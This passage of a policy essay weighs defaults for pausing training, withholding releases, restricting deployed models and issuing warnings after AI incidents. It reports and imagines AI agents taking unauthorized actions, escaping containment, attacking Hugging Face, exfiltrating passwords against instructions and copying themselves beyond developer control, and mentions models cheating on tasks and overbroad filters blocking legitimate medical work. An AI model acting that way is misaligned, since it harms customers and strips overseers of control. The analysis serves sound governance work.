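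| Anthropic's promise to pause | Nothing, because Anthropic withdrew it | Nobody | Not needed | Yes | Never tested | Better safeguards, but also pressure to find reassuring test results |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Any suspicious run that staff can't clear | Its own researchers | A checkpoint | Not relevant, since the run is the danger | Easily | Too new to judge |

Halts did the least harm when nobody outside the company depended on what was halted, and they were least effective at preventing harm when others still had the same capability. There are only eight cases, and most became public because something had gone wrong, so they probably under-represent restrictions that worked without drawing attention. None involved a model about to kill large numbers of people, so they are a poor guide to how well a halt would work against a danger of that size.

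### Five defaults

The comparison supports a different default for each kind of decision. The review dates are proposals that nobody has tested.

| Decision | Default | Main reason | Exception | First review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Pause it | Only the developer depends on it, and a checkpoint saves the work | Runs without tools or a network connection, and isolated tests that could explain the alarm | After 2 weeks |
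| A new release | Withhold it | Nobody relies on it yet | Release it with the dangerous ability blocked | After 30 days |
| A model in wide use | Restrict it or revert to an older one | A sudden stop harms people who had no say | Stop it if it is doing severe harm or the older model shares the fault | After 24 hours |
| A defensive use | Keep it for vetted users | Attackers may have a substitute | Stop it if the model itself is untrustworthy | After 7 days |
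| A warning | Send it | It costs little, and the sender can correct it | Hold back details that would help an attacker | After 24 hours |

### Training runs and new releases

The evidence for pausing training is good but narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks and remained competitive. Anthropic's pause also shows how lower-risk training can continue. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability. Most training had resumed by September, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools. Restarting after such work is complete seems wiser than restarting on a fixed date, because an OpenAI agent escaped again soon after the first pause ended.

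A year-long halt would raise the problem of less careful rivals, and neither company's experience is much evidence about a halt that long. Research on ciphers is also a partial exception, because a long pause would delay warnings that defenders need.

None of the eight cases is a clean test of withholding a new release. The recall of Fable 5 came closest, because the public had used the model for only three days and lost little. If Anthropic had delayed the launch until it finished the stricter filter, customers would have missed the same weeks of use without having to change anything twice.

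Blocking one ability may be enough, however. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with a very broad filter on biology questions because waiting for a more precise one would have taken weeks or months. In the meantime, doctors and biologists put up with needless blocks. The updated models Anthropic released around the start of September were expected to interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI similarly released Astra broadly but at first reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

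A filter works only while the developer controls the model, so the exception should not cover open-weight releases. Withholding a model from the public does not restrict its use inside the company. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been released, so a developer also needs the training default.

### Models already in use

The recall is weaker evidence than it appears for restricting a model instead of stopping it, because even a complete stop did limited harm after three days. The removal of Claude from the military is a better test, because refusing untested updates would have addressed most of the stated danger. California's freeway ban for Waymo was a similarly targeted restriction.

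Feldgoise and colleagues also want officials to ask how they will verify that a measure worked. A company that disables a model's access to email should check that the model can't reach the same mailbox through a calendar program.

Restriction is the wrong default if nobody can identify which ability is dangerous. A model that deceives its users may do harm through ordinary advice, which no filter on hacking or biology would catch. Restriction is also wrong when the damage is severe and already under way, because a partial measure that fails wastes hours. Some customers may also be protected from shutdowns or restrictions. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* quotes a White House national security memo under which no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on. A developer with military customers therefore needs to agree on an emergency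 procedure with the government in advance.

### Defenders and warnings

Commerce eventually adopted the fourth default when it let Mythos 5 return to what Anthropic described to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The Hugging Face case supports this default less strongly, because the investigators found a substitute and nobody has shown that the delay caused harm.

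Developers can't always make the exception on their own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had forced American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Frustration over Hugging Face's blocked requests then led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort, but it also suggests that defenders who lose access to a model will switch to one that nobody can restrict.

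Time matters to defenders as well. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their letter as calling this period the "defenders' window". Several signatories sell the tools defenders would use, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. Still, if the window is even roughly that short, a halt of several months could use up most of it.

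A company can vet who uses the model, but this doesn't show what the model will do. If the model disobeys instructions, a hospital's security team is in as much danger as anyone else, and perhaps more, because the team has given the model access to its network.

Of all the defaults, sending warnings has the clearest support in the cases. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem weeks before anyone told the victims or the leaders handling the incident. Forlini reported that the agents had hacked four unnamed services besides Hugging Face, so several organizations could have used earlier notice. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is the main counterexample, because it helped cause a recall that prevented little. But the officials who overreacted had few milder options ready, and a warning that lists possible responses is less likely to lead to an overreaction.

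A warning is useless if nobody is prepared to act on it. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran exercises in 2025 in which a frontier laboratory was losing control of a model. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. It also describes a warning scale that runs from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control. Such a scale helps the person who receives a warning distinguish a strange log entry from an escaped agent.

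### Temporary measures that nobody reviews

Waymo's confirmation checks outlasted the early deployment they were meant for, and Lutnick's order on Fable 5 was open-ended. Neither measure had a required date for reviewing whether the original concern remained.

Such measures accumulate. A company that added one a month and removed none would have 60 after five years. If each blocked $100,000 worth of harmless work a month, together they would cost the company $6 million a month. If each instead lapsed after three months unless renewed, and none needed renewing, only three would be in force at a time, costing $300,000 a month.

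When a measure lapses, the faulty model should not automatically come back into use. If the review of a paused training run is missed, the run can stay paused while the question goes to someone more senior. The developer is paying for idle chips, so it is unlikely to leave the review undone for long. When the halted model supports a hospital service, keeping it off hurts people outside the company, so a full stop that nobody renews should turn into a milder measure, such as running an older model that has passed its tests.

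Other fields set such rules before the emergency. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report signs of a possible outbreak within a fixed time. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then notice, for instance, that every hospital planned to switch to the same backup. Those filing plans could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha expects companies to resist because filing would expose their trade-offs to regulators and competitors.

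### The case for halting whatever the cost

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has warned about advanced AI for more than 20 years. Its concern is *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at every mental task. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds it with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". MIRI says on its website that the alignment problem, how to make an AI reliably do what people intend, is not on track to be solved in time.

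In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI make an argument that doesn't require believing catastrophe is likely. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Anthropic's chief executive has spoken of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. Societies already take strict precautions, such as those in nuclear power, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

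They then argue that developers can't remove the danger by being careful. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to predict what a model will do in a new situation, or to edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers still haven't solved problems that are much easier, such as jailbreaks and models that cheat on their tasks. A mistake with a superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

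On this view, waiting for clearer evidence is dangerous because nobody can predict when in training a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that can run it, and far more computers can run a model than can train one. Better defenses won't be enough either, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favor the attacker. Even where defense wins in the end, attacks may come first. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, which discusses the summer's incidents, argues that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, so more models may escape unless developers deliberately slow down.

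The harm done by the halts in the table is tiny compared with the loss of everyone's life. A late ambulance, 18 days without Fable 5 and a few weeks of idle chips would not change the decision even if they were a thousand times worse.

Exceptions also encourage abuse. OpenAI could arguably have met its promise to halt by writing new standards. Anthropic widened its exception for reckless rivals before dropping its own promise altogether, and the Pentagon exempted the users who were hardest to move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejects any middle ground. He thinks some companies are worse than others but says "all of them should be treated the same way by the law", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

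Many who warn against halting also profit from continuing. Anthropic ran the tests that made the recall look pointless, OpenAI sells the security tools it says defenders urgently need, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone involved. By contrast, half of US adults in a September poll cited by Frazier and Klaassen said AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that it would someday destroy humanity.

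### What the advocates would actually stop

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide agreement banning any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, which have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run below 10²² could produce what takes 10²⁴ today.

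Under this plan, existing models could keep running, so a hospital would keep its scan reader and a security team would keep the model that reads its logs. The plan is therefore compatible with the defaults above for models in wide use. It conflicts with them on training, where it replaces a two-week pause with a much longer one. That pause would last until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, which could take decades.

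In the plan, the value of a pause also depends on who else stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

Supporters of an international halt concede that it has drawbacks, including lost benefits and new surveillance powers that a government could abuse. If sanctions failed, member countries might use other means to disrupt a forbidden project, and a strike on a data center could start a war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, answer that the present course carries similar dangers, since advanced AI could also lead to war between great powers or permanent authoritarian rule.

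### The numbers at which each side is right

The dispute is easier to see if we count both sides of the break-even comparison in lives. About 8 billion people are alive. In one scenario, a long worldwide halt would lead to 2 million deaths because medicines would arrive later and poor countries would grow more slowly. In a more pessimistic scenario, it would lead to 100 million. Both death tolls are invented. The table shows how much of the danger the halt would have to avert to break even.

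| Chance of extinction without a halt | Share averted must exceed, if the halt costs 2 million lives | Share averted must exceed, if it costs 100 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | No share is high enough |
| 0.1% | 25% | No share is high enough |
| 0.01% | No share is high enough | No share is high enough |

If the chance of extinction is 10%, as many experts estimate, an enforced worldwide halt is worth 2 million lives even if it fails 99 times in 100. It is worth 100 million if it removes an eighth of the danger. An opponent has to argue that extinction is very unlikely, that delay would be extremely harmful, or that the halt would avert almost nothing because secret projects would carry on. Any of these could be true, but pointing to the cost of the recall or of idle chips is not enough. For anyone who also counts future generations,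 an even smaller reduction in risk would justify a halt.

The same arithmetic is much less helpful when the question is whether to switch off one model. If switching it off leads to ten deaths, and the chance of extinction is 10%, the halt is justified if it reduces that chance by one part in 80 million and a mistake if it increases it by the same amount. Nobody can measure so small a change, or even be confident whether the halt would raise or lower the risk. The halt might give officials useful practice, but it might also turn out to be a false alarm, and Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

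When we can only guess whether halting a model would raise or lower the risk of extinction, the harm to patients and the risk of break-ins are better grounds for the decision. But if the model itself could plausibly escape and cause a catastrophe, halting it would avert a large share of the risk, and it should be halted no matter which hospitals use it.

The advocates' most practical point is their warning about exceptions, and these defaults contain five. But a rule without exceptions can also fail. Anthropic abandoned its promise partly because the promise demanded more than the company was willing to do. A narrow exception may last longer than an absolute rule if it expires and someone with no financial stake has to approve it. Profit is a reason to check a company's claims before relying on them, but companies can profit from halts too. If nobody may train a larger model, whoever has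 the best one today keeps its lead.

### A crisis that involves all five decisions

In this invented example, a developer's monitors show at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its main model has copied passwords from a customer's network to an outside server, against explicit instructions. The customer was using the model to investigate a break-in. The same model flags urgent scans in 200 hospitals. Its successor is being trained with reinforcement learning and is due to launch next month. Nobody yet knows whether an attacker tricked the model, whether it has done this elsewhere or whether the successor would do the same, and the executive on call isn't answering.

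| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor's training | Save a checkpoint and pause | Test the checkpoint on an isolated machine for the same behavior | Resume only runs without tools, unless staff can explain the cause |
| The planned launch | Take it off the calendar | Leave it off | Set a date for the next review |
| The hospitals | Cut the model's access to other software and switch to the older model | Test the older model for the fault | Keep it if it passes, or move to a rival's model |
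| The network defenders | Cancel the model's passwords and switch to another developer's model | Check a sample of its recent findings by hand | Let vetted teams use it again only if the cause is known and fixed |
| The warning | Tell the affected customer, the other defenders and the hospitals | Tell the government and other developers | Publish what is safe to publish |

The hardest decision in the first hour is what to do about the hospitals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the fault also affects the scans, and that it would then harm 40 patients a day. Leaving the model on would harm an expected 8 patients a day. Switching it off and having doctors sort the scans by hand would harm 5 a day, because some urgent scans would wait too long. The older model is slightly less accurate, which would harm one patient every two days, and it has a 30% chance of sharing any fault that affects the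 scans. Switching to it is the best choice, because it would harm an expected 2.9 patients a day.

By Monday evening the best option may have changed. If tests confirm that the older model shares the fault, its expected harm rises to 8.5 patients a day, and the hospitals should sort the scans by hand until a rival's model is ready. The 24-hour review is meant to catch this, because a hospital that switched to the older model at 10 a.m. and didn't check again would be using the worst option without knowing it.

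The exception to the default for defenders applies here because the model has disobeyed its instructions inside a network it was meant to protect. The defenders are vetted, but that doesn't make the model safer. They need a fallback from a different developer, which Hugging Face had by luck. The customer whose passwords leaked should be called first, since it can change them within the hour and nobody else can.

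If investigators find on Tuesday that the model has copied itself to machines outside the developer's control, reverting the hospitals is no longer enough. The developer should stop every copy it runs, in case they are helping the escaped ones, and the hospitals have to use a rival's model or work by hand. Officials would then look for the outside machines. Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, though the law would probably slow officials down.

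If no copy has escaped, the main decision left at the end of the week is whether to resume training the successor. A developer following these defaults would restart the full run once it could explain the theft of the passwords and testers had repeatedly failed to reproduce it. Scher and colleagues would keep a run of that size stopped for years, because a team that has fixed one fault still can't predict what a more capable model will do. The hospitals could keep using the older model under either plan.
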